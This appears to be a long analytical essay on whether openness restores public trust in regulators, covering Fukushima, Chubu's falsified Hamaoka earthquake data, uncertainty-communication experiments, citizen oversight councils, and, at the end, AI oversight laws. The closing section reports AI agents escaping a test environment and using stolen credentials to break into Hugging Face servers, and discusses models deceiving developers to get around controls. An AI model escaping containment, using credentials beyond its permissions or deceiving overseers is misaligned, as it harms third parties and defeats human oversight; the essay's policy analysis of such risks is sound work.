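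Poortinga, Aoyagi and Pidgeon come closest to measuring trust in regulation itself. In January 2007, 19% of a national sample of 959 agreed that "current rules and regulations are sufficient to control nuclear power". In July 2011, 9% of a second sample of 1,399 did. Agreement was already low before the accident, so it had little room to fall. Interviewers questioned both samples in their homes, so a change of method does not explain the fall. Part of it could predate the accident, because an earthquake in July 2007 caused a leak of radioactive water at another TEPCO plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. Agreeing that the rules are sufficient is also not quite the same as trusting the people who enforce them.

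### Why British opinion held steady

The accident seems to have changed British attitudes to nuclear power very little. Poortinga and colleagues compared surveys from 2005, early 2010 and August 2011. About a third of people had a favourable impression of nuclear power each time. The share who thought its risks outweighed its benefits fell from 36% to 28% between 2010 and 2011, although the last survey was online and the earlier ones were face to face, which may have affected the answers.

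British surveys show steady attitudes to nuclear power after Fukushima, but they do not show whether trust in the British regulator changed. The share of people confident that the government adequately regulated nuclear power rose from 32% in 2005 to 41% in 2010, but nobody repeated the question after the accident. The closest later question, from August 2011, was about preparedness rather than regulation, and 31% were confident that Britain was prepared for a major nuclear accident.

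Distance is the obvious explanation. Britons did not have to leave their homes or worry about what their children ate at lunch. They could also tell themselves that such an accident would not happen in Britain, which has no comparable earthquakes or tsunamis. After Chernobyl, too, people's attitudes to nuclear power depended on whether they blamed that reactor and its operators or the technology in general. The Japanese inquiries had concluded that officials and managers could have prevented the accident, which might have worried British readers more than a tsunami did. But Poortinga and Aoyagi (2013), in *Public Perceptions of Climate Change and Energy Futures*, an earlier version of the study, thought that these findings had probably not reached the British public.

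The two countries also differed before 2011. Japan had already had a series of nuclear accidents, including one that killed two workers at a fuel plant in Tokai-mura and a steam explosion that killed several more at the Mihama power station. In 2000 an inspector who had worked at Fukushima Daiichi told the ministry that TEPCO was hiding cracks in its equipment. Officials gave his name to TEPCO, and the public heard nothing until 2002, when the company admitted that it had falsified inspection records for years. Japanese people could interpret the events of 2011 in light of this history, much as Cumbrian sheep farmers judged claims about Chernobyl by the Windscale fire.

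Japan had the accident, the evacuations, the misleading statements and the earlier scandals, while Britain had none of these in recent memory. Comparing only two countries cannot show how much each difference contributed. It does show that a severe accident doesn't always damage attitudes to nuclear power in places where people hear about it.

### A regulator designed to be watched

The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced NISA in September 2012. It has five commissioners, and the law separates it from the industry ministry by placing it under the environment ministry and guaranteeing its independence. Most of its first staff came from NISA, but a new rule restricted their return to ministries that promoted nuclear power. *Lessons From Fukushima* puts the NRA's staff at about 500 soon after its creation, compared with roughly 3,000 at the American NRC.

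The NRA made transparency one of its founding principles. It streams its commissioners' meetings, its press conferences, and the sessions at which companies defend their applications. It also publishes the documents and records of staff meetings with power companies. An online archive is meant to keep all this searchable for decades. The first chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, also avoided the old assurances of safety. When the NRA found in 2014 that the Sendai plant met its new standards, he told reporters he would not call the plant safe.

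Surveys of public opinion of the NRA have run almost every year since. The latest is in the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *令和７年度原子力施設等防災対策等委託費（原子力規制委員会広報総合評価・分析）事業報告書* (2026), a consultant's study of the agency's publicity. In this online survey, 7,100 people in their twenties to sixties, at least 150 from each prefecture, said how far they could trust the NRA as a source of information about nuclear power.

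| Respondents | Trust it | Neither | Distrust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 38% | 47% | 15% |
| Those who had heard of the NRA (4,131) | 50% | 37% | 13% |
| Those who had not (2,969) | 22% | 60% | 18% |

More people trust the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) than distrust it, and the largest group has no opinion. Trust was the same in areas with nuclear plants as in the country as a whole. The survey question is too different from the one in Poortinga and colleagues' surveys to show how far trust has risen since 2011. Trust in Britain's Food Standards Agency is much higher, at 79% among people who know something about it, but that agency is twelve years older and deals with a less divisive subject.

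The consultants advised the NRA to make itself better known, on the grounds that people who know of it trust it more. But people who follow public affairs may be both more likely to know of the NRA and more willing to trust official bodies, so awareness itself may not create the trust. The consultants report that awareness has fallen from 70–80% just after the agency's creation to about 50% in recent years. In this survey, 58% had at least heard of it.

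Few people see what the NRA publishes. Among those who had heard of the agency, 14% had visited its website and 9% had watched its videos. Nearly all of the 339 videos it posted in the ten months to January 2026 had between 100 and 2,000 views. The share of website visitors who rated the amount of information positively rose from 51% in fiscal year 2020 to 62% in fiscal year 2025, though the agency had just redesigned the site.

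The NRA publishes a great deal, but this has not made its reasoning clear, either. The consultants also held group interviews with 30 people in December 2025. Most knew the NRA's name but not what it did, and many found its website wordy and bureaucratic. Supporters and opponents of restarting reactors both felt that nobody had properly explained why a plant had passed. In the larger survey, people who trusted the agency tended to mention expertise and independence in their written reasons. Those who distrusted it used words such as "government", "accident" and "lies", which suggests that some of them were still judging it by what happened in 2011.

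### Treated water and restarts

Public trust in TEPCO mattered again when the company ran out of space for the contaminated water at Fukushima. TEPCO filters the water to remove most radioactive substances, but the process can't remove tritium, a form of hydrogen. For years the company gave the impression that tritium was the only significant substance left. In 2018 it acknowledged that about 80% of the treated water in its tanks still exceeded the limits for other substances and would need filtering again.

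TEPCO began releasing treated and diluted water into the sea in August 2023. By then, people no longer had to rely on the company's word alone. The NRA had approved the plan, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had reviewed it and arranged for laboratories outside Japan to analyse samples. Although TEPCO still controls access to the tanks, these checks come close to independent verification.

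Most people seem not to have noticed the outside checks. JAERO's *原子力に関する世論調査 (2024年度)* (2025) describes a survey of 1,200 people in October 2024 by an organisation that spreads knowledge about the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Only 31.8% had heard that the release met the international agency's standards, and only 30.6% that monitoring of the sea had found nothing abnormal. The survey still showed little sign of alarm. Half of respondents wanted to support Fukushima's fishing industry, and 37.9% said the release would not affect what they bought. Respondents ticked statements from a list, so those who didn't tick the one about shopping may not have cared enough to do so. The share interested in how the release was going had fallen by 6.3 percentage points in a year. The outside checks can't have reassured people who had never heard of them, though they may have helped to limit attention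 to the release by giving journalists nothing to expose.

Opinion on nuclear power has softened as well. In the same survey, 58.1% accepted its use at least for now, though most of them wanted Japan to phase it out eventually. Another 4.9% wanted to stop at once, and a third did not know, 12.5 points more than in 2014. A third of the undecided, or about one respondent in nine, said they were unsure because they could not tell which information to believe. People also tended to think that restarts lacked public understanding, even when they did not object themselves. By September 2026, eleven reactors were running, according to ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data* (2026), which attributes the growing acceptance partly to fuel costs, so support for restarts can rise without any increase in trust in the regulator.

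### Falsified earthquake data at Hamaoka

Chubu Electric's Hamaoka plant is on the coast about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo, in an area where scientists expect a very large earthquake. After Fukushima, the government asked the company to shut it down. Chubu applied in 2014 and 2015 to restart two of the reactors, which required showing the NRA how strongly the ground might shake and that the plant would survive.

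Engineers estimate the shaking by simulating earthquakes many times, because the results depend on assumptions about how the fault breaks. Chubu told the NRA that it had generated 20 sets of seismic waves under different conditions and picked the one closest to the average as its "representative wave". But employees had chosen the wave they wanted and then selected 19 others that made it look average, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026).

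This is hard to detect. Suppose the model's runs average 1,000 units of shaking, and one in four comes out below 800. An engineer who wants a figure of 700 can run the model 80 times, keep the 20 or so results below 800, and submit the one nearest their average. Each of the 20 is a genuine output, so an official who recalculated any of them would find no mistake. The engineer deceives the official by withholding the other 60 or so runs.

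A committee of outside lawyers appointed by Chubu reported in September 2026. It examined 225 suspect assessments, found improper practices in at least 208, and had too little material to judge the other 17. The falsification had begun by about 2012, before the company applied to restart the reactors, and employees had warned about it in 2019 and 2021. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that senior managers dismissed the warnings. The committee did not directly link the president or the chairman to the manipulation, but found that top managers had harshly reprimanded the restart team over delays.

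The case came to light through a whistleblower, not through the NRA's review. In 2023 the agency had broadly accepted Chubu's estimate of the shaking. The whistleblower's tip led to months of investigation before the NRA suspended its review in December 2025. Chubu announced the problem on 5 January 2026. In September its president and chairman said they would resign, and the company decided to withdraw its applications.

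The NRA had conducted the review largely in public, but this had not exposed the fraud. As late as September 2025, anyone could watch a seven-hour session on YouTube that dealt partly with Hamaoka. Viewers and officials both saw only what the company had chosen to submit. The agency's five most-watched videos of the year were all about Hamaoka, but it posted them in January 2026, after the news had broken.

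The NRA can catch some kinds of manipulation. In 2020 its staff noticed that another company, Japan Atomic Power, had rewritten descriptions of rock samples from beneath its Tsuruga plant, because they could compare two versions of the same records. In 2024 the agency refused to let a reactor there restart because of a possible active fault. Chubu's employees had made their selection before submitting anything, so the NRA had no earlier version to check against.

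To catch that, a regulator would need the complete log of simulations or would have to set the conditions before the company ran them. The European Union's advance-notice rule for pesticide studies is a similar safeguard. The NRA could also run the model itself, which would take more specialists but give it a figure that did not come from the applicant. Whistleblower protection costs much less and worked in this case, but only after two earlier warnings inside the company had failed.

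No published survey yet shows whether Hamaoka has damaged trust in the NRA. The survey of 7,100 people came out in March 2026, months before the lawyers reported. People could blame the agency for accepting false data for years, or credit it with stopping the review when it learned the data were false. How it treats Chubu may influence which view they take. Japanese media reported on 1 December that NRA staff had put the case in the most serious of four categories, and that a penalty was likely by the end of the year (张, 2026, *日本一核电站抗震数据造假被定为“最严重”级别*).

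Chubu has submitted an improvement plan to the industry minister and disciplined seven former executives, according to *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026). It asked the man who was president during the misconduct to return half of six months' pay. Chubu still intends to reapply to restart the two reactors, and the NRA will then have to decide how much of the company's new earthquake data to accept.

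## Whether openness restores trust

Japan's new nuclear regulator publishes its records and streams its meetings, but few people look at them, and those who did could not have spotted Chubu's false earthquake data. Governments often promise more openness after losing public trust, as Britain did when it set up the Food Standards Agency, but they can mean several different things by it.

In the invented river town, the regulator could publish its data by putting the results of every water sample online. It could admit uncertainty by saying that the solvent level is probably between 20 and 60 micrograms per litre. It could open its meetings so that residents hear officials debate closing the paint factory. Or it could give outsiders power by letting a residents' committee take its own samples or order the factory to stop work.

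These policies guard against different failures. Published data would let a chemist catch a mistake in a calculation, and an open meeting might show that the minister was pressing for a higher limit. But if inspectors had sampled the wrong bank of the river, someone from outside would have to take a sample to reveal the error.

### Published records and open meetings

Research mostly finds that openness increases trust in government slightly or not at all. *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?* (2022), a meta-analysis, combined 436 results from 49 studies and found a small positive average effect of 0.13. The effect was weaker for openness about how officials make decisions and for information that governments released through computers. A regulator that streams its meetings does both, so the effect on trust is probably smaller than average.

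Surveys tend to exaggerate the benefit. Ripamonti's thesis reviewing this research points out that many of them use the same respondents to measure both openness and trust. Someone who likes an agency may call it open and trustworthy without having read anything it published. Experiments avoid this problem, and their results are more ambiguous. *Transparency and trust* concludes from three experiments that openness is a "hygiene factor", something people miss when it is absent but give little credit for when it is there. Openness could even lower trust among people who were disappointed by how open the government was. Slovic's students also gave a nuclear plant almost no credit for withholding nothing.

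Some people may still respond well to openness. In the online experiment reported in *Transparency and Trust in Government*, participants who knew little about the subject thought the government less competent when it disclosed little. When it disclosed a lot, those inclined to distrust government thought it more benevolent, while those inclined to trust it did not change their view. An average across both groups would understate the effect on distrustful people, whom a discredited agency most needs to reach.

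A regulator may also have better reasons to publish than winning trust. The review *25 Years of Transparency Research* concludes that openness works better at increasing participation, improving financial management and reducing corruption than at building trust.

### Stating uncertainty in numbers and in words

Officials often fear that admitting doubt will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 people, that tested whether this happens. In the first, participants read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure could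 be somewhat higher or lower.

On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in the report's writers averaged 4.55 with the single figure, 4.58 with the range and 4.19 with the verbal caveat. The table shows the combined results of all four experiments in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual answers vary. By convention, researchers call an effect of 0.2 small and one of 0.8 large.

| Effect compared with giving no uncertainty | Numerical range | Verbal caveat |
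|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Giving the figure as a range barely reduced trust in the source, while a vague caveat reduced it somewhat. Adding the word "estimated" did not reduce trust, but only because readers did not notice that it meant the figure was uncertain.

The researchers then ran a test on the BBC News website, surveying 1,531 readers of a real story about unemployment. Some had read that the rate was 3.9%, and others that it was an estimated 3.9%, between 3.7% and 4.1%. Those who saw the range considered the figure less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians who produced it about as much as the others did.

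Later studies have mostly found the same. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, and some also saw a range of 10% to 34%. Even this wide range had no clear effect on trust in the source, and no way of expressing uncertainty raised it. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust, and 23 of the studies found none individually.

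An average near zero can hide opposite reactions, which older research on environmental health risks found. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, Johnson and Slovic found that discussing a range made the government seem honest to most participants in one study. In a follow-up, as many people disagreed with this as agreed, and about a third thought the government seemed less competent. A later analysis of several studies found that a range suggested honesty and competence to between 25% and 49% of participants, and dishonesty and incompetence to between 8% and 20%. A regulator that admits uncertainty may therefore seem more honest to some residents and less competent to others.

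People's existing beliefs may help explain why they react differently to uncertainty. In van der Bles and colleagues' experiment on migration figures, people hostile to immigration trusted the figures less overall, but they reacted to the uncertainty the same way as everyone else. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, instead expected doubts to reduce trust in a source more when the evidence agreed with what people already thought. On that view, a nuclear regulator that attached a caveat to good news would lose more trust among supporters of nuclear power than among opponents.

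### Frank and reassuring messages

Admitting a drawback is harder for officials than giving a range, because it may put people off something the officials want them to accept. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance* (2021), Petersen, Bor and colleagues compared vague descriptions of a vaccine with frank ones that disclosed either good or bad features. More than 13,000 people took part, half of them Danes and half Americans, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*.

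Frank information about the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to accept it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to accept it, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. An agency that expected to need the public's trust again the following year therefore had good reason to disclose side effects, though a health minister who had to fill vaccination centres that month might still have wanted to keep quiet about them.

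*Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* (Kerr, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) compared persuasive texts from official bodies with balanced versions, rewritten to give risks as well as benefits, describe the quality of the evidence and correct likely misunderstandings. For COVID-19 vaccines, participants trusted both versions about equally. For a new nuclear plant, they trusted the balanced version more, but those who read the persuasive one expressed stronger support for nuclear power. A body responsible for both regulating and promoting nuclear power would be tempted to publish the persuasive version for that support, even though readers trusted it less.

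The balanced texts did best among people with neutral or negative views of the subject. This is consistent with the earlier finding that distrustful people discount good news about the nuclear industry, because a balanced text also includes the problems that sceptics already have in mind. Sceptics therefore have less reason to suspect the writer of hiding those problems.

Expressing more doubt than the evidence justifies can do harm. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its website from saying that vaccines do not cause autism to saying that a link could not be ruled out. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) describes a study of nearly 3,000 Americans in which some read the old text and others the new. Those who read the new text considered vaccines riskier and had less trust in the health authority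 behind it. The researchers think officials can admit real uncertainty but should keep it in proportion to what is known. Readers' lower trust in the CDC may have been reasonable, since the new text described the science less accurately.

### When the first statement proves wrong

Officials often have to correct themselves after an accident, so an experiment that includes a correction is more informative than one that measures trust only once. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) asked 328 people in Britain to imagine a government representative announcing a vaccine. Half read a confident statement that the vaccine was 60% effective. The others read that it was between 50% and 70% effective and that the data did not allow a more precise estimate. Everyone then learned that, according to the best research,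 the figure was closer to 40%.

After the announcement, people who heard the confident version and people who heard the cautious version, which gave a range, trusted the representative equally. The correction lowered trust in both groups, but it lowered it further among those who had heard the confident version, leaving a gap of 0.34 standard deviations. Admitting uncertainty therefore limited the loss of trust, even though the corrected figure of 40% was below the lowest figure in the range. The range may not account for the whole difference, because the cautious announcement also explained why the data were limited and said that the vaccine would "hopefully" reduce infections, while the confident one said that it would.

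A larger experiment supports the result. In *When evidence changes*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues had 800 people read a fictitious health authority's statement that a new vaccine had no link with inflammation of the heart muscle. Later evidence overturned the statement, but the authority lost less trust if it had originally acknowledged uncertainty. Batteux and colleagues review studies in other fields, where the results are less consistent. Forecasters who had admitted uncertainty fared better after a terrorist attack and after wrong predictions about investments, but admitting uncertainty made no detectable difference in a study of geological forecasts.

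### From health messages to accidents

Officials responding to an accident seldom have a statistical range to publish. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, distinguish numerical margins of error from gaps in knowledge and from disagreement among experts. Margins of error usually do little harm to trust, while disagreement often lowers it. At Three Mile Island, officials did not know the state of the core, and NRC staff disagreed in public about whether a hydrogen bubble might explode. The experiments on ranges therefore tested the form of uncertainty that those officials were least likely to face.

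When officials do have a range, it may be far too narrow. The scientist who made the early estimate of the Gulf leak had a range that officials could have published, but the true flow was more than five times its upper limit. The official in Batteux and colleagues' study was wrong by a much smaller margin, and nobody knows whether admitting uncertainty would help as much after an error as large as the one in the Gulf.

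The two situations also differ in blame, because a health authority announcing a vaccine did not cause the disease, whereas a regulator reporting a leak may have failed to prevent it. Residents could take "we don't know how much escaped" as an admission that the inspectors had never done their job. Like the earlier experiments on regulators, the vaccine experiments don't vary whether the information came from a company.

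Accidents also last longer than experiments, and people near a damaged plant may hear officials admit ignorance every day for weeks. Gretton and Mastroianni knew of no research on how repeating such messages affects trust. The most relevant study they describe concerned an invented micro-organism in tap water about which experts disagreed. Canadian participants trusted the government marginally more when it called the situation a potential risk and recommended precautions. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that officials should tell residents what to do as well as what is still unknown.

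The experiments are most relevant to choosing between a confident claim and a qualified one on the first day. They give no reason to think that false confidence would have protected officials in any of the accidents described earlier, and little reason to think that candour alone would have restored trust once it was lost.

### A citizens' council in Alaska

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. PWSRCAC, the council set up afterwards for local people, states in *About the Council* that Congress identified complacency in the industry and among regulators as a root cause. The law itself, U.S. Code's *Terminal and tanker oversight and monitoring*, is worded more cautiously. In it, Congress found that "many people believe" complacency contributed to the spill, and that involving local citizens was one way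 to combat complacency.

The Prince William Sound Regional Citizens' Advisory Council operates under a contract and a federal law. In February 1990 a group of citizens signed the contract with Alyeska, the company that runs the trans-Alaska pipeline and the tanker terminal at Valdez. The contract guarantees the council annual funding and independence from the company for as long as oil flows through the pipeline. The Oil Pollution Act, which Congress passed later that year, required citizens' councils for Prince William Sound and for Cook Inlet, also in Alaska.

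The council has a secure position but little formal power. According to PolicyRisk's *Terminal and tanker oversight and monitoring*, the law allows such councils only to give advice and to sue only to enforce a contract. The citizens' board that impressed Slovic's students, by contrast, could shut a nuclear plant down. If the students were responding to that power, their answers are weak evidence of how much trust an advisory council would earn.

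Alyeska funds the council that monitors it. The budget began at $2 million a year, and the two sides renegotiate it every three years, according to PWSRCAC. Alyeska has essentially no control over the council's work within the scope of the contract, and the council may go beyond that scope if it uses other money. Regular negotiations could still give Alyeska some influence, but the company can't easily withhold money it is contractually bound to provide. The council also needs Coast Guard certification, for which it reapplied in November 2025.

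Ginsburg, Sterling and Gotteherer (1994), who worked for the council, called it a "national experiment" in giving citizens a voice in corporate decisions. It is a weak experiment on trust because Congress did not choose at random which ports would have a council. Measuring the council's effect on trust would require polls from before 1990, or from a similar port without a council. On the Gulf coast, where residents had no such council, distrust stayed high for three years after the Deepwater Horizon spill. But Alaska and the Gulf differ in so many other ways that the comparison is weak evidence of what a council could have changed.

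### France's local commissions

France has built outside scrutiny into its nuclear industry differently, through local information commissions. A 1981 government circular led to the first ones, according to ANCCLI (2017), the commissions' national federation. A 2006 law gave them a general mission to monitor nuclear safety, radiation protection and the plants' effects on people and the environment, and to inform and consult the public. Each commission covers at least the emergency plan area around its site.

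The commissions' members include local politicians, environmental groups, employees' representatives, business people and experts, with some members from abroad if the site is in a border area. The operator and staff from the nuclear regulator may attend the meetings (ASNR, 2026), and the commissions publish their minutes online. They can order their own studies and environmental measurements, so they need not rely only on the operator's figures, but they cannot close a plant.

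The commissions can make little use of their power to order studies without money. Poulliat reminded the environment minister in *Question écrite n° 17274* that the 2006 law allowed commissions with their own legal status to receive a share of the tax on nuclear installations. According to a reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the government had never put this into effect because it was too complex. In a parliamentary question, another deputy put the commissions' total need at €7 million, less than 1.4% of the roughly €500 million the tax raised each year. Their money came instead from local authorities and a state budget managed by the nuclear regulator. The commissions' budget rose by almost 70% in 2012, the year after Fukushima, but the regulator still managed money for the bodies meant to monitor it.

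The commissions' effect on trust in the regulator is hard to separate from the effects of everything else about French nuclear power, and the national survey described at the beginning can't isolate it. A useful study would compare people who know of their local commission with similar people who don't, ideally before and after an incident at the plant. The two groups need to be similar because knowing about the commission might be a sign of interest in public affairs, as seems possible with knowing about Japan's nuclear regulator.

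### When openness reveals more faults

Opponents of disclosure can argue that it gives people more reasons for distrust. Suppose the river regulator finds 12 faults a year at the paint factory and has always announced the worst three. If it starts to publish all of them, residents will hear of four times as many faults even though the factory is no more dangerous. If bad news also affects trust more than good news does, as Slovic argued, the 12 announcements could do more harm than any number of clean inspections could repair.

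Disclosure can lower trust in this way, and the experiments in which openness disappointed people suggest that it sometimes does. But the argument holds only if the other nine faults would otherwise have stayed secret. With Windscale, mad cow disease and TEPCO's ban on the word "meltdown", the concealed information eventually came out, and people learned about the concealment as well as the danger. In Eiser and White's study, managers who missed a danger and hid their mistake lost far more trust than those who admitted it. Disclosure also has not visibly damaged trust in Europe's food authorities, which rose after the EU opened companies' safety studies to the public.

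Slovic's 1993 article reported that people in France rated the risks of nuclear power as high as Americans did, but had much more trust in the experts who managed it. In France, scientists and engineers ran the nuclear programme for the state and made decisions with little public involvement. The United States had a more open and combative system, with public hearings, lawsuits and a press that looked for failures. If this comparison is right, a regulator doesn't need openness to win trust, and openness may even make trust harder to win.

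A comparison of two countries can't establish that much. The Vietnam War and Watergate had damaged Americans' trust in their government, and France was partly open, with local commissions dating from 1981. By November 2024, only half of French adults considered EDF a trustworthy source on nuclear matters. That does not look like unquestioning faith in the experts who run the plants, though it doesn't show a decline, because the question differs from the ones Slovic discussed.

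The French example shows that people can fear a technology and still trust those in charge of it. It also shows that a high level of trust proves little about whether experts deserve it, since French citizens in the 1980s had few ways to find out. British beef consumers were in a similar position.

### Trust in the right places

*What we don't understand about trust* (O'Neill, 2013) objects to aiming for more trust, arguing that sensible people want to trust those who deserve it and mistrust those who don't. *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017) gives the example of Bernie Madoff, a financier who defrauded hundreds of people of billions of dollars over almost two decades. Trusting him more would not have helped his clients. O'Neill and Bardrick want to ask instead whether an institution is trustworthy in a specific matter.

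On this view, most experiments measure the wrong thing. They measure average trust, when they should measure how often people judge a regulator correctly. Suppose an honest regulator and a dishonest one each have the trust of half the public. Publishing glossy reports would raise trust in both to 60%. Letting outsiders test the water instead would raise trust in the honest regulator to 70% and cut trust in the dishonest one to 30%. Average trust would be higher after the glossy reports, but the share of correct judgements would stay at 50%, while the water tests would raise it to 70%.

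The evidence on whether people can make such distinctions is mixed. Participants punished the official whose confident claim proved wrong more than the one who had been cautious, and they trusted a balanced text about nuclear power more than a persuasive one. But they made poor use of statistical ranges. When van der Bles and colleagues halved the range around an unemployment figure, people trusted the figure slightly more, but doubling the range did not make them trust it less. In the experiment on Europe's food authority, people responded well to a description of its scientific standards, but they could not check the description, and a worse agency could have supplied the same one.

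O'Neill's argument is therefore stronger as a criticism of seeking trust for its own sake than as a plan for ordinary citizens. Few residents can judge a toxicology study, even if the regulator publishes all of it. They can more easily judge whether a competent person independent of the company has reviewed it and was free to object.

### Reliance with scepticism

*Scepticism, reliance and risk managing institutions* (Pidgeon, Poortinga and Walls, 2007) proposes a model of critical trust, a mixture of reliance and scepticism. Under this model, a regulator can accept that residents doubt it and give them a way to have its claims checked, rather than trying to win them over or leaving them to judge every claim themselves.

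Some British evidence suggests that people can trust a regulator and be sceptical of it at the same time. In Poortinga and Pidgeon's survey, scepticism formed its own factor, so the same person could score high on both scepticism and trust. In focus groups about two British safety regulators, people who relied on a regulator also complained that it was underfunded or acted only after something had gone wrong. In the 2003 survey on genetically modified food, most people similarly wanted both separate regulators and a role for the Food Standards Agency.

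Sceptical reliance can also be mere resignation. A family beside the river may doubt the regulator but drink the water because it can't afford to move, and a survey might record this as critical trust. Their reliance is more than resignation only if their doubts can lead to something. Distrust alone doesn't seem to produce people who can check a regulator's figures. According to SciPod's (2023) summary of research on nuclear policy in Europe, civic vigilance remained underdeveloped in Spain despite deep mistrust of the state. There was little room for debate based on different kinds of expertise, and politicians often used nuclear issues to attack each other.

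Local residents can take their doubts to Alaska's council and France's commissions, which have staff or experts who can follow up. Most residents don't need to read the results or attend meetings for this to work, but the people who check need access to information that the operator did not select for them. A local committee that could review only what Chubu submitted would have been no better placed than the regulator to catch the fraud.

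## What this suggests for governments that oversee AI developers

A government that oversees advanced AI gets most of its facts from the companies that build it. A developer trains a model on its own computers, tests it before outsiders have seen it, and decides when to release it. The paint factory's regulator at least had monitors at the fence, but officials who oversee AI have no similar way to check what a company's unreleased model can do.

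In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) had escaped from a test environment. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers, and obtain information they needed for a task. The break-in hurt nobody and did little economic damage. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, which published a detailed report in late August. This was an outside check, but it depended on an invitation from the company under investigation.

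### Where officials get their information

Before releasing a model, a developer usually gives it dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a computer network, and records how far it gets. The developer publishes some of the results in a document called a system card. It also publishes a safety framework, which describes the results it would consider dangerous and how it would respond. Officials have these documents and the developer's reports of serious incidents.

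Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has conceded the weakness of this arrangement. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but he wrote that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

Test results also depend on how hard the testers try. Suppose a model breaks into a practice network in 5% of attempts with plain instructions, and in 60% with better tools and several tries at each step. A regulator that receives only the 5% figure would find no mistake by checking it, which is the position Japan's nuclear regulator was in with Chubu's earthquake data.

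### Company disclosure and outside audits

Three American states have passed laws on the most powerful "frontier" AI models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely largely on companies disclosing information, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the two laws require the same safety frameworks and reports on new models. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The table also draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

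| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Published report on each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

New York also nearly required audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an earlier version of the bill that required a yearly independent audit and a published summary. Legislators dropped the clause after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

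The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the Illinois law as a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work. But the auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, so a company with a flawed framework could still pass. For example, if the paint factory's written plan had been to sample the wrong bank of the river, an auditor could have correctly certified that the factory followed its plan.

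The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The law forbids either from having a financial interest in the other and says that payment can't depend on the result. An auditor might still be lenient with a client in the hope of getting next year's contract. Alaska's citizens' council is better protected from this pressure because its contract with the pipeline company lasts as long as the oil flows. The state may also not see what matters most in the audit report, because the developer keeps the full version and sends the state a redacted copy.

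Illinois's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or loss of control of a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a "catastrophic risk", defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A company must also report when a model deceives it to get around the company's controls, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

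The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so the Illinois law would probably have required a report only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in that way. Even then, lawyers could dispute whether the incident counted, because the definition excludes tests designed to provoke deception and the agents had escaped from a testing ground. OpenAI would make the initial judgement about whether it counted.

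In Illinois, large developers must send the state's emergency management agency a confidential summary every three months of any catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. The agency's yearly public report, starting in 2029, will contain only anonymous, combined information about incidents. Confidentiality has a good purpose here, since a full account of how a model helped design a weapon could help someone else build it. But an official who reassured the public while holding an alarming summary would repeat what officials did with the unpublished worst-case estimate for the Gulf spill.

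The penalties are modest. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, including a false statement, and up to $3 million for later ones. The strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, for which a first fine would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

### Washington, Brussels and London

The US federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the leading companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026 to police themselves. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) analyses a proposal to make developers submit models to a federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, before release. The centre could not block a release, and a company could release its model if the centre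 missed its deadline. The requirement's effect would therefore depend on whether the centre had the staff and tools to test models on time.

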